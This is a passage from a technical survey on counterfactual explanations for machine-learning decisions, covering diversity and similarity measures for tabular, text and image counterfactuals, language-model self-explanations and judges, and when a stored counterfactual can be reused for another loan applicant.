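The first term penalises counterfactuals that miss the desired decision y, the second penalises cost, and the third rewards diversity. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the three terms.

To calculate diversity, the explainer fills a table K with the similarity of every pair and takes the table's determinant:

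Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), diversity = det(K)

Identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1, and this falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses Euclidean distance in this formula, and *GradCFA* (2026) uses Manhattan distance.

For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so a pair's diversity score also gives its similarity score. Artelt and colleagues introduce the overlap count in *Why Here and Not There?* as a measure of diversity, but it directly measures similarity. It is small when two counterfactuals differ, and their method minimises it.

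A provider can thus find interchangeable counterfactuals by using any diversity measure and looking for low values instead of high ones. The choice of distance still matters. Ana's two options have a diversity of 0.98 if the bank uses Euclidean distance in thousands of dollars, and 0.72 if it uses scaled Manhattan distance.

The determinant is less suitable for lists of several counterfactuals, because it gets close to 1 as soon as they are moderately far apart. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) reports three measures for DiCE. On two of its datasets, the determinants were nearly equal (0.976 and 0.979), but the average distances between pairs were 21.7 and 38.6. The smallest distances between any two counterfactuals were 12.3 and 10.8, so the lists with the larger average distance also contained the closer pairs. The smallest distance is the most useful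 of the three measures for finding a counterfactual that another could replace, since the average can be high even when two counterfactuals are almost identical.

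## Comparing counterfactuals in text and images

Ana understands income and savings, so she can at least interpret a distance in dollars between two of her counterfactuals. The raw features of a photograph are pixel values, and those of a film review are words. Distances between these features can be poor measures of similarity. Two counterfactuals that darken the same person's hair in slightly different shades can differ in thousands of pixels and so be far apart, although they show nearly the same change. Deleting the word "not" from a review changes only one word but can reverse the review's meaning.

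### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that adversarial examples and counterfactuals are solutions to the same minimisation problem. However, someone refused a loan can understand the decision when told that $15,000 more in savings would have changed it, whereas faint changes to scattered pixels explain nothing to the person looking at the picture.

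Wachter and colleagues recognized that counterfactual explanations overlap with adversarial examples, and they gave two reasons for the difference. The first was that work on adversarial examples uses the wrong distance measures, which favor tiny changes spread over many features. Browne and Swift respond with an attack that makes a network misclassify most images by changing a single pixel. This change is visible and as sparse as possible, but it still isn't an explanation. The second reason was that adversarial images aren't real images and so don't describe possible worlds. But some of them still fool a model after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

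Browne and Swift conclude that the altered parts of a counterfactual need to mean something to the recipient. Income is meaningful in a way that the redness of one pixel isn't, although mathematically both are just numbers in a list. If they are right, rescaling pixel distance cannot establish that two counterfactuals give the same reason. Someone first has to translate the changes into meaningful units, such as parts of an object or aspects of a film.

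Restricting the search to realistic images doesn't fully solve this, because image classifiers have erratic local quirks even among realistic images, as Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. One explainer could exploit such a quirk while another finds a change the model responds to more generally, and both counterfactuals would be valid and plausible. Their explainer, SCE, searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier to avoid the quirks.

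### Edit distance and embeddings

The simplest distance between two texts is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

closeness(a, b) = 1 − editdistance(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

where |a| is the length of text a. They also convert each text into an embedding and take the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 minus the cosine distance. Both scores compare the input with the endpoint. Nothing in the formulas prevents someone from applying them to two endpoints, but that is a different use, and it can go wrong.

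Suppose a model labels a film review positive if the review praises the plot or the acting. It gives a negative label to the review "The plot is thin and the acting is not good." Here are three valid counterfactuals.

- A: "The plot is thin and the acting is good."
- B: "The plot is thin and the cast is superb."
- C: "The plot is good and the acting is not good."

A and B share a reason, the acting, and C has a different one. The crudest embedding lists how often each word occurs, so the cosine is easy to calculate by hand. The last column is the Jaccard overlap between the sets of words that each counterfactual changes in the original review. A changes "not", B changes "acting", "not" and "good", and C changes "thin".

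| Compared with A | Word edits | Closeness | Cosine similarity | Overlap of altered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (same reason) | 2 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| C (different reason) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Original review (negative) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | n/a |

Closeness and cosine similarity both rank C as nearer to A than B is, and both rank the original review as nearest, even though the model gives it the opposite label from A. Only the overlap of altered words correctly ranks B as nearer to A than C is.

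A learned embedding reflects synonyms and word order, so it would probably do better on B. Negation is harder for embeddings, a problem that *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls "negation blindness". The paper points out that semantic similarity is usually defined mainly by topic and leaves out negation, and all four of these reviews are on the same topic. Running the sentiment model on each text would rule out the original review, which isn't a valid counterfactual, but it wouldn't separate B from C.

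Taking the embedding from the classifier itself may not help to distinguish two counterfactuals. *TIGTEC* (2023), an explainer for text, offers this as an alternative to a general sentence embedding when it measures the cost of a counterfactual. A sentiment classifier is trained to tell positive from negative, so its embedding should separate A from the original review. But it may not separate A from C, because both are positive.

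Comparing counterfactuals by their embeddings is also circular if the explainer has already used the same embedding in its search. The explainer in *Why Are You Wrong?* (2025) rewrites descriptions of 3D objects and optimises for cosine similarity to the original, so the paper also evaluates similarity separately. This seems a sensible precaution for anyone comparing two counterfactuals from such a system.

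The choice between an embedding and a tabular distance can change the result a lot. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had the language model Llama 3.3 70B classify houses by price from written descriptions of four features, so every counterfactual existed both as text and as a row of numbers. They measured how much farther each counterfactual was from the input than the closest valid endpoint, as a share of the largest distance in the dataset. This gap averaged 0.14 with both Gower and scaled Manhattan distance, 0.10 with scaled Euclidean distance and 0.58 with a sentence embedding.

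### Comparing what the edits touch

Kalyvas and colleagues also measure whether an edit touches the right part of the text. Their datasets come with marks showing which words people consider evidence for the label. The measure is the share of edits that fall inside the marked words:

ESMP = edits inside marked words / all edits

This compares an edit with human opinion, not with another edit. When the researchers told models to identify the key evidence before editing, ESMP and closeness rose, but fewer of the edits changed the model's decision. This matters for reuse because two counterfactuals can alter the same sensible-looking words even though only one is valid.

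The overlap of altered words is a reasonable starting point for comparing two counterfactuals of the same review. Counterfactuals of different reviews may have no altered words in common, so comparing them requires labels such as "acting" or "plot". People choose these labels, and a label can group words that the model treats very differently. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) give an example from feature attribution in *EXSUM*. In one positive review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP value of 0.48. Words that are even more positive, such as "flawless", had values at least that high only 3.1% of the time. Readers can easily recognize a strongly positive word, but they can't infer much from that about how much the word affects this model's prediction.

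### Perceptual distance between images

Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes almost every pixel value, though nobody would notice. Perceptual distances are meant to ignore differences like this. The most common one, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), runs both images through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal responses:

LPIPS(a, b) = Σₗ mean over positions of ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗ − bₗ)‖²

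Here aₗ and bₗ are the normalised responses of layer l at one position in the image, and ⊙ denotes element-by-element multiplication by the weights wₗ. The weights come from people's judgements about which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original. That is a good reason to use LPIPS to measure how different two images look, but those people weren't judging whether two images give the same reason for a decision.

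Unlike most measures in this area, LPIPS has been used to compare counterfactuals with each other. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) introduces DiME, an explainer that gives a different result each time it runs. Its developers ran it five times and averaged the LPIPS distance over all pairs of results. DiME scored 0.213, compared with 0.044 and 0.086 for two versions of an earlier explainer, DiVE. The developers interpreted the higher score as greater diversity, but they included failed attempts, so some of the images weren't counterfactuals.

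*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), which introduces a rival explainer, ACE, raises a more serious objection. ACE scored only 0.110 at first, and 0.144 after its developers added more randomness. They argue that DiME's higher score comes partly from changes to regions that should have stayed the same, such as the background. Two counterfactuals with different backgrounds and the same added smile are far apart by LPIPS but give the same reason. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024), which also averages LPIPS between counterfactuals of the same image, reports that greater diversity tends to come with lower overall quality. A low LPIPS distance is therefore decent evidence that two counterfactuals look alike, but a high one may reflect different reasons, irrelevant changes or lower quality.

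### Comparing which attributes changed

Another approach describes images by named attributes, such as whether a face has a beard or a smile. A common measure is the mean number of attributes changed. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) lists it alongside SimSiam similarity, the cosine between embeddings of the input and the counterfactual. Both check that the counterfactual is still close to its input.

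Counting the changed attributes isn't enough to compare two counterfactuals. Bender and colleagues illustrate their approach with a classifier that changes its decision from "blond" to "not blond" if the hair gets darker, but also if the person gains a beard. Each counterfactual changes one attribute, but only the beard exposes a fault in the classifier. Comparing the sets of changed attributes would distinguish the two, since their Jaccard overlap is 0. This comparison only works for attributes on the list being checked, and it is only as accurate as the software that detects them.

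SCE, the explainer from the same paper, groups counterfactuals without needing names for what changed. It represents each change as a vector in an image generator's internal space and clusters the vectors across the whole dataset by cosine similarity. This nearly tests whether two counterfactuals make the same kind of change, even in photographs of different people. However, SCE uses the clusters only to rank its results, and a direction in that space may not correspond to a single reason.

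### Forcing edits onto the same part

Some explainers build a counterfactual from two photographs, one of the bird whose classification is being explained and one of a bird of another species. They divide the network's internal version of each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and copy cells from the second into the first until the model's decision changes. An earlier method chose whichever cell most raised the probability of the other species, so it could replace a wing with a head.

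Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, added a second network that estimates whether two cells show the same part:

P(i, j) = exp(uᵢ · vⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · vₖ / τ)

The vectors uᵢ and vⱼ are this network's descriptions of cell i in the first photograph and cell j in the second. The constant τ controls how strongly the best match dominates. At each step, the explainer picks the copy that maximises

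log(probability of the other species) + λ · log P(i, j)

with λ set to 0.4. They tested it on photographs in which people had marked points such as the beak. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the share of copies that joined matching points rose from 8.3% to 35.3%. On dogs, it rose from 3.7% to 16.4%. This is a large improvement, but most copies still didn't match.

The choice of second network mattered. In a simpler version of the method, features from a network trained to classify the same birds gave 10.1% matching points. Features from a network trained without labels gave 22.0%, almost as good as those from one trained on the marked points themselves (22.2%). Vandenhende and colleagues explain that a bird classifier learns to tell types of beak apart, so it's bad at recognising that both are beaks. Someone comparing two counterfactuals has the same reason not to rely on the features of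 the model being explained.

They also tested whether matching parts help people. Twenty-five paid participants used only the highlighted regions to learn to distinguish pairs of species, with 155 pairs in total. They classified 80.5% of new photographs correctly with the new method and 76.7% with the earlier one. For photographs chosen because the new method matched parts much better, the figures were 82.1% and 64.3%. Choosing photographs this way deliberately exaggerates the difference, but the result does suggest that mismatched parts confuse people.

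This method matches the input with the photograph of the other species, not one counterfactual with another. A provider could use P(i, j) to check whether two counterfactuals alter the same part, but would still need to know how that part changed, because a redder beak and a longer beak are different reasons.

### Counterfactuals that language models write

A language model can write a counterfactual for its own decision in plain words, so readers don't have to interpret pixels. But Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models' predictions often did not match their own counterfactuals.

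Mayne and colleagues investigated this with seven models and three small datasets, on incomes, house prices and heart disease. The datasets contained every possible combination of feature values, so the researchers could get a model's decision on all of them and find the closest counterfactual. When they asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 always gave a valid one, but it overshot the closest one by 16%, 42% and 50% of the largest distance in the three datasets. When they asked for the smallest possible change, the overshoot fell to 2% or less, but only about 40% of o3's counterfactuals were valid. Across all seven models, the models gave the closest counterfactual 3% of the time with the first request and 15% with the second.

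For houses that o3 had priced below $1.5 million, it suggested the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. That house has four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. These counterfactuals have identical endpoints, so they are interchangeable by any measure of distance between endpoints, but they're nearly useless because the suggested change is so extreme.

Larger models may be better at producing valid counterfactuals. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families and found that the share of valid counterfactuals rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and general ability, perhaps because even their smallest model was fairly large.

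None of those models is recent. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a related task. The models had to explain why a fixed set of rules had denied a request, usually with the rules in front of them. In one example, a family applies for public housing but has assets above the limit and owns a home, either of which disqualifies them. A model explained that their assets were too high. This is true, but if they reduced their assets and reapplied, they would still be denied because of the home.

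Arunkumar V counts an explanation as successful if some change to the features it cites would reverse the decision. When several reasons applied, explanations from the five frontier models succeeded in 92 to 99% of cases, and those from the smallest open models in 23 to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the frontier models' average fell to 84%.

The study also provides a practical way to compare written explanations. A language model lists the features each explanation cites, and the lists can then be compared as sets. To check this step, Arunkumar V labelled 200 explanations by hand. Agreement on the cited features was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and in 95% of cases the two sets of labels matched on whether the explanation succeeded. These figures are good, but they rest on one person's labels.

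### Language models as judges

A provider could skip the lists and ask a language model directly whether two explanations mean the same thing. *CGBench* (2025), a benchmark in clinical genetics, uses such a judge on 2,680 explanations written by experts. The judge decides whether a model's explanation refers to the same evidence as the expert's and draws the same conclusion from it. One version of the judge is given only the two explanations, another is also given the question, and the last is given the scientific paper as well. The benchmark's developers calibrated the judge against a manual review, with help from a medical trainee.

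*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) reports agreement figures for a simpler task, in which a judge read five short responses and scored how closely they agreed in meaning. Two experts scored 100 such lists and settled their differences by discussion. The judge gave the same score as the experts 66% of the time and was within one point 91% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). That is adequate for averages over many cases, but less reassuring for deciding whether one particular explanation can replace another.

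Two explanations can also be the same in some respects but not others, and a judge should probably score each respect separately. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had different models explain whether a person or an AI had written a text. They used Claude Opus 5.5, checked against two human annotators, to match up the evidence in pairs of explanations for 2,854 documents. The explanations mostly cited the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, but they agreed less on which piece of evidence was decisive. The decisive piece matters most for a counterfactual, because it's what the recipient would change.

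Explanations with the same content can differ in how useful they are. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, took the sentence that had most influenced a model's answer to a question and presented it either in a fixed template or in a fluent rewrite by another model. They then tested how much each version helped a judge, GPT-5-mini, predict the first model's answer to a different question. The template raised the judge's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, and the rewrite raised it by only about 2. People may be less sensitive to wording than this language model was, as VanNostrand and colleagues' comparison of formats suggests.

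The wording of the question to the judge matters at least as much. Arunkumar V had three language models rate explanations of denials that had several causes. When they were asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the models gave high marks to 84 to 89% of explanations, and the chance that they rated a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one was only 56 to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. When they were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, that chance rose to 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma-4-31B, but only 67% for Qwen3.8-27B. A provider would therefore be better off asking the judge whether acting on the explanation would work, and first testing the judge on cases where the right answer is known.

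## Testing whether a counterfactual works for another input

Before a provider gives Ben a counterfactual computed for Ana, it can check whether it works for him. What it has to check depends on whether Ben receives Ana's endpoint or her change. In the cache example, her endpoint would get him approved, but her change would leave him 2 points short. As long as the model stays the same, a reused endpoint can fail only by requiring a change that is too large or that he can't make.

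Let x₁ be the applicant whose counterfactual the provider has stored, c₁ the stored endpoint, v = c₁ − x₁ the stored change, and x₂ the new recipient.

| | Reusing the endpoint | Reusing the change |
|---|---|---|
| Where the recipient ends up | c₁ | x₂ + v |
| Does the model approve? | Yes, if it hasn't changed | Not necessarily |
| Cost to the recipient | Depends on the recipient | Same as for the first applicant |

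### How much extra a reused endpoint can cost

Excess cost is the cost of the reused endpoint for its new recipient minus the lowest cost of any endpoint available to them, d(x₂, c₁) − cost\*(x₂). For Ben, Ana's endpoint has a cost of 14.42 and his own has a cost of 14.31, so the excess is 0.11. A provider that skips the search for Ben won't know the 14.31, but it can still calculate an upper bound on the excess from the distance between the two applicants.

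The argument depends on Leofante and Potyka's lemma that, for two inputs with the same decision, the distances to their nearest counterfactuals differ by at most the distance between the inputs.

1. Ben could move to Ana's position first and then follow her counterfactual, so d(x₂, c₁) ≤ d(x₁, x₂) + cost\*(x₁).
2. Ana could likewise move to Ben's position and follow his, so cost\*(x₁) ≤ d(x₁, x₂) + cost\*(x₂). This is the lemma.
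3. Combining the two gives

d(x₂, c₁) − cost\*(x₂) ≤ 2 · d(x₁, x₂)

Ana and Ben are 2 apart, so the bound is 4, far above the actual excess of 0.11. But no general bound can be lower than twice the distance between two people, as the model that rejects values between 0 and 10 shows. Suppose the explainer gives someone at 5 the counterfactual 0. Someone at 5.1 would have to move 5.1 to reach 0 but only 4.9 to reach 10, so the excess is 0.2, which is twice the distance of 0.1 between them.

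A provider can often get a tighter bound on the excess from distances it already has. It can calculate d(x₂, c₁) directly, and by the lemma, cost\*(x₂) is at least cost\*(x₁) − d(x₁, x₂). For Ben, this lowers the bound from 4 to 14.4 + 2 − 13.4 = 3. Other stored cases can tighten it further. If the cache also holds an applicant with an income of 47, savings of 10 and a cost\* of 14.8, then Ben's cost\* is at least 13.8, and the excess is at most 0.7.

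The bound depends on several conditions:

- **The stored endpoint is the closest one.** If it costs up to ε more than the closest, the bound becomes 2 · d(x₁, x₂) + ε. Most explainers rely on search heuristics and come with no known ε.
- **The same distance measure applies to both people.** If raises are harder to get in Ben's job than in Ana's, a distance that treats them alike says little about his excess cost.
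- **The measure is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.** Squared distance doesn't. In the example with 5 and 5.1, the squared costs are 26.01 and 24.01, an excess of 2, while twice the squared distance between the two people is only 0.02.
- **The model gives both people the same decision.**

Features that people can't change cause a different problem. Suppose the bank requires 100 points from applicants under 30 and 120 from everyone else. Ana is 29. Fay is 30, with the same income and savings. If the distance counts a year of age as 1, they are 1 apart and the excess cost of Ana's endpoint for Fay is at most 2. It is zero, because Fay's cheapest route to approval is to make Ana's changes and also turn 29, which she can't do. If Fay copies only the income and savings, she scores 100 and the bank refuses her. The cheapest change she can actually make is to reach an income of 60 and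 savings of 30, at a cost of 22.4.

The proof fails because it requires each applicant to pass through the other's position. A provider can repair the proof by reusing endpoints only between people who match on every fixed feature, and by leaving those features out of the search. The two people must also match on features that can change in only one direction, such as level of education, because the proof requires each person to be able to move to the other's position.

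### When a change fails

For a linear score, the effect of a change doesn't depend on the starting point. Ana's change adds 30 points to anyone's score. It takes her from 70 to exactly 100, so for anyone else

f(x₂ + v) = 100 − (f(x₁) − f(x₂))

Ben starts 2 points below Ana, so the same change leaves him 2 points short of the threshold. It also fails for every other applicant who scores less than 70, even one who earns a dollar less than Ana. If her neighbours are scattered evenly around her, the change fails for half of them.

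The share of other refused applicants for whom a change does work is its transfer validity:

transfer validity of v = (number of refused inputs xᵢ with f(xᵢ + v) ≥ t) / (number of refused inputs tried)

The transfer validity of Ana's change is the share of refused applicants who score at least 70. That share includes people for whom the advice is absurd, such as Eli, who scores 99. He needs only $200 more income and $400 more savings, but Ana's change would require him to find $18,000. High transfer validity is therefore not enough, and the provider should look at excess cost here too.

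Adding another $1,000 in savings makes the change work for Ben. A change of (6, 13) takes him to (54, 23), which scores exactly 100. But this only lowers the cut-off from 70 to 68, so the next applicant below Ben still fails. To cover everyone within a given distance of Ana, the provider has to lengthen her change by that distance, because the worst-placed neighbour is that much further from the boundary than she is.

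With other models, a counterfactual that works for one input can fail for another with the same score. At the bank that also approves any income of at least $65,000, Ana and Cleo both score 70, and Cleo's closest change is a $13,000 raise. The same raise takes Ana to an income of $63,000 and a score of 83, so she fails both the income test and the score test.

What holds for every model is the identity

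x₂ + v = c₁ + (x₂ − x₁)

If one applicant makes the change computed for another, the result differs from the other applicant's endpoint by exactly the original difference between the two applicants. The change therefore works for nearby applicants if and only if the model approves the area around that endpoint.

### The assumptions people make, and how to check them

In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old loan applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would get the loan with a balance of $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. By then her age and income will differ from those in the counterfactual, so her plan relies on assumptions that go beyond the explanation. Günther and colleagues identify three that someone in her position might make.

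**Monotonicity** means that going further does no harm. Let X be a set of approved points that contains the endpoint c. It is monotonically increasing in feature j if raising that feature by any amount, from any point in X, keeps the approval:

f(x + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every x in X and every λ ≥ 0

where eⱼ is a step of 1 in feature j alone.

**Stability of the counterfactual** means that the recipient doesn't have to hit the endpoint exactly. There must be lower limits l and upper limits u, one of each per feature, with c strictly between them, such that

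f(x) ≥ t for every x with l < x < u

**Stability around the input** means that the same change works for similar people. This is the condition discussed earlier, and the change to a closest endpoint can never meet it. A closest endpoint also fails the condition for stability of the counterfactual, because every box around it contains points slightly nearer to the input, which the model refuses.

Ana's larger change of (7, 14), which takes her to (57, 24) and a score of 105, meets all three. The bank approves everyone with an income above 56 and savings above 22. It refuses everyone with an income between 47 and 60 and savings between 9 and 20, but would approve any of them after the same change. Ben is in that box. Cleo is just outside it because her savings are exactly 9, although the change would also take her score to 105. A box is easy to describe to an applicant, but it can exclude people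 for whom the advice works.

### Computing the regions

Günther and colleagues compute these boxes for decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether savings are below 20, and all cases with the same results reach the same leaf and get the same decision. The results that lead to a leaf set limits on the features, so each leaf is a box.

The method treats the leaf that contains the endpoint as the region where the counterfactual is stable. To find where it is stable around the input, the method subtracts the change from every point in that leaf and keeps the points that also fall in the input's own leaf. Everyone at those points is refused now and would land in the approved leaf after the same change.

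Suppose a small decision tree approves anyone with an income of at least $40,000 and savings of at least $20,000. Ana has an income of $50,000 and savings of $10,000, and her stored advice is to save another $12,000. Subtracting $12,000 from the approved leaf's savings threshold gives $8,000, and Ana's leaf covers savings below $20,000. The advice therefore works for anyone with an income of at least $40,000 and savings of at least $8,000 but less than $20,000.

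The calculation is fast and exact for a single tree. A forest or a neural network doesn't have one leaf to read off, so a provider would need another way to certify a region, or would have to test a sample of points.

### What the cards tell applicants

The card described earlier, which advises an applicant to put 100 marks in a savings account, comes from such a tree, trained on the South German Credit data. It shows which applicants get the same advice and what the recipient can and can't change in the meantime. The advice stays valid for any savings above 100 marks, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other credits don't affect it, but a new job or another dependant might.

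Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could make the advice stop working, and a bank that reused only the counterfactual would have no way to warn them.

A second card concerns a tree trained to predict income from California census data. The card's advice for someone with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. The advice holds for 32 hours or more, but only if the person's education goes no higher than a master's. According to the card, applicants aged 33 to 52 with a bachelor's degree who work 25 to 31 hours "are advised of the same changes".

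That wording doesn't specify whether they share the endpoint or the change. For someone on 31 hours, the same endpoint means one more hour a week, while the same change means seven more. In the region that Günther and colleagues construct, the same change works for everyone, but a person on 31 hours would surely prefer to hear about the endpoint. A card meant for reuse should give the endpoint and let each recipient work out the change they need.

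Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards reduce misunderstandings, and they leave user studies to future work.

### What one counterfactual reveals about the neighbours

A provider or an outsider can skip these calculations and infer Ben's result from stored counterfactuals only if the model's complexity is limited. This is true even with a thousand stored cases near Ben. Günther and colleagues show why in their theory of informative explanations.

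The theory starts with a class F of models that the bank might be using, which stands for what the recipient already knows. Learning the model's output for x₀ narrows F to F_predict, the models that give this output. Learning the explanation narrows it again to F_explain, the models for which the explanation would also be correct. Now draw a random sample S of other inputs and list every combination of outputs that the remaining models could produce on it. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, the list gets shorter:

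F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S

Suppose the recipient knows only that the score is a continuous function, and the explanation is a single approved point c. A random sample will almost surely miss c. A continuous function can take any values at a finite number of points, so for any combination of outputs on the sample, some continuous model produces them and also approves c. The explanation is therefore uninformative, because it rules out no combination of outputs.

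Having many counterfactuals doesn't help, because the same construction works for any finite number of them. Without other knowledge of the model, even a million cached endpoints therefore prove nothing about the next applicant. They may still be good statistical evidence, but this definition only counts what the recipient can exclude with certainty.

The theorems in the explanation cards paper follow from the same idea. If a counterfactual comes with a box in which the model approves everyone, a random sample has some chance of landing in the box, and any point that does rules out the models that refuse it. A counterfactual that is stable, or stable around the input, is therefore informative. Monotonicity from the endpoint alone isn't enough, because it covers only a line, which a random sample almost surely misses.

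Other kinds of knowledge can take the place of a box. If the recipient knows that the endpoint is the closest one, they also know that the model must refuse every point in the region nearer to the input. A closest endpoint is never stable, but it still shows where neighbours fail. The earlier lower bound on Ben's cost used this information.

A limit on how fast the score can change is more useful for reuse if the explanation includes the endpoint's score. At Ana's bank, the score changes by at most about 2.24 per unit of distance. The endpoint (57, 24) scores 105, which is 5 points above the threshold. Dividing 5 by the limit gives a distance of about 2.24, and the bank must approve every point within that distance of the endpoint. By the identity above, the change (7, 14) then works for every applicant within the same distance of Ana. A provider may be able to compute such a limit for a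 neural network, but it could be too loose to guarantee approval beyond a tiny region.

Günther and colleagues stress that informativeness is an easy requirement to meet. Even a box one cent wide would satisfy it, so the cards show the size of the region.

### Paying for a margin

An explainer can also look for an endpoint with room around it from the start. Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues (2023), in *Generating robust counterfactual explanations*, give the example of an applicant who is told to get a $200 raise and gets $199. Their explainer, CROCO, tries to keep down the recourse invalidation rate, the probability that the model refuses a slightly altered copy of the endpoint:

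Γ(c) = probability that the model refuses c + ε, for random noise ε

The invalidation rate is meant for people who imprecisely carry out the changes recommended to them. But if the noise ε has the same distribution as the differences between Ana and other applicants, then c + ε is where those applicants end up after making her change. One minus the invalidation rate then equals the transfer validity of her change, if we exclude applicants the bank had already approved.

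We can easily calculate how much extra change a margin requires at Ana's bank. Suppose income and savings each have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.

| Invalidation rate | Transfer validity | Cost to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13.4 |
| 10% | 90% | 16.0 |
| 5% | 95% | 16.7 |
| 1% | 99% | 18.1 |

A change that works for 95% of applicants like Ana is about a quarter larger than the one that works for half of them. Ana has to make all of the extra change herself, unless the bank gives her the smaller change and stores the larger one for others.

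For most models there is no such formula, so CROCO has to estimate the rate by sampling. Counting refusals doesn't suit a search that follows gradients, because the count jumps as the endpoint moves. CROCO therefore uses the model's predicted probability of approval, f, and averages 1 − f over K noisy copies to get Θ̃. The model refuses a copy when f is at most t, so each refusal adds at least 1 − t to the total. Allowing a margin m for sampling error, Guyomard and colleagues prove that

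Γ(c) ≤ (m + Θ̃) / (1 − t)

with probability at least 1 − exp(−2m²K). For K = 500, m = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the bound is 0.2 + 2Θ̃ and the probability is above 99.9%.

With these settings the bound cannot go below 20%, even if the model is certain about every copy. Guyomard and colleagues ran CROCO with targets as low as 5%. The bound could not have guaranteed a rate that low, but the measured rates were typically below the target.

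The CROCO paper compared CROCO with PROBE, an earlier explainer with the same aim but a rougher approximation of the invalidation rate, and with the method of Wachter and colleagues. The experiments used three datasets, on income, credit and reoffending, and altered only the numerical features. On the credit data, CROCO's endpoints were both closer to the input and less often invalidated than PROBE's at every noise level. The same was true on the reoffending data except at the lowest noise level, where CROCO's endpoints were less often invalidated but farther from the input. PROBE's invalidation rate often exceeded the one the user had requested. Both explainers nearly always had lower invalidation rates than Wachter and colleagues' method, and their distances from the input grew with the noise level. A better search can thus reduce the extra distance needed to tolerate noise, but can't eliminate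 it.

### Uncertainty as a warning sign

A provider that can run only a limited number of checks might want to know in advance where reuse is risky. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, suggest examining the model's uncertainty. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is high where similar cases have different outcomes, from epistemic uncertainty, which is high where the model had little training data.

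They report that aleatoric uncertainty is a good indicator of where counterfactuals are stable. With their best measure of uncertainty, the rank correlation between the two quantities ranged from −0.45 to −0.89 across ten datasets. Two other measures did worse, and one of them gave a positive correlation on two datasets.

However, they correlated uncertainty with the distance from an input to its counterfactual, here the nearest training example with a different label. They didn't test how much the counterfactual changes when the input does. The result shows that counterfactuals are closer to their inputs where the classes overlap, which is unsurprising.

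Keeping counterfactuals close to their inputs helps a little with reuse, because the endpoints of two neighbours then can't be far apart. But Zhu and colleagues point out that where the classes overlap, a small difference between two people can easily reverse the decision, so a change borrowed from one person is probably more likely to fail for another there. A provider could reasonably treat high aleatoric uncertainty as a reason to store endpoints rather than changes.

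Their proposal for epistemic uncertainty seems more directly useful. When this uncertainty is high, they would withhold the explanation and tell the recipient that the model lacks data on similar cases. A cache could apply the same rule before each lookup.

### A procedure for one request

A provider can run the checks that take the least computation first, so that it rejects a bad match early. Suppose Cleo asks for an explanation from the bank with two routes, and the cache returns Ana's.

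1. **State the purpose and the tolerance.** The bank wants to give Cleo advice, and it accepts an excess cost of up to 1.
2. **Check actionability.** Cleo must be able to alter every feature that the counterfactual would change for her. For any feature that she can't alter, the bank replaces the stored value with her own.
3. **Query the model once,** at the point Cleo would actually reach. For Ana's endpoint, this is (56, 22), which scores 100. If the endpoint is unchanged and the model is the same, the bank can skip this step, but it needs the query after replacing a fixed feature, when reusing a change, or after retraining. This query would have caught Fay's case.
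4. **Bound the excess cost, and compute it if the bound is too loose.** Ana's endpoint costs Cleo 13.6. The sharper bound gives an excess of at most 13.6 + 2.2 − 13.4 = 2.4, which is over the tolerance, so the bank can't accept on this basis. A fresh search shows that the real excess is 0.6.
5. **Compare the message.** Ana's counterfactual and Cleo's own use different routes to approval. As advice, either will do, but an auditor who wants a record of each route would have to reject the match.

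The fourth step is a problem because the bank can compute the exact excess cost only by running the search that the cache was meant to avoid. The general bound requires no search, but to guarantee an excess of at most 1, the bank could reuse endpoints only between applicants at most 0.5 apart. It would have to reject Ana's endpoint for Ben, even though that endpoint is almost perfect for him. To allow more reuse without searching every time, the bank needs evidence about how well reuse usually works.

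### Setting the tolerance from held-out pairs

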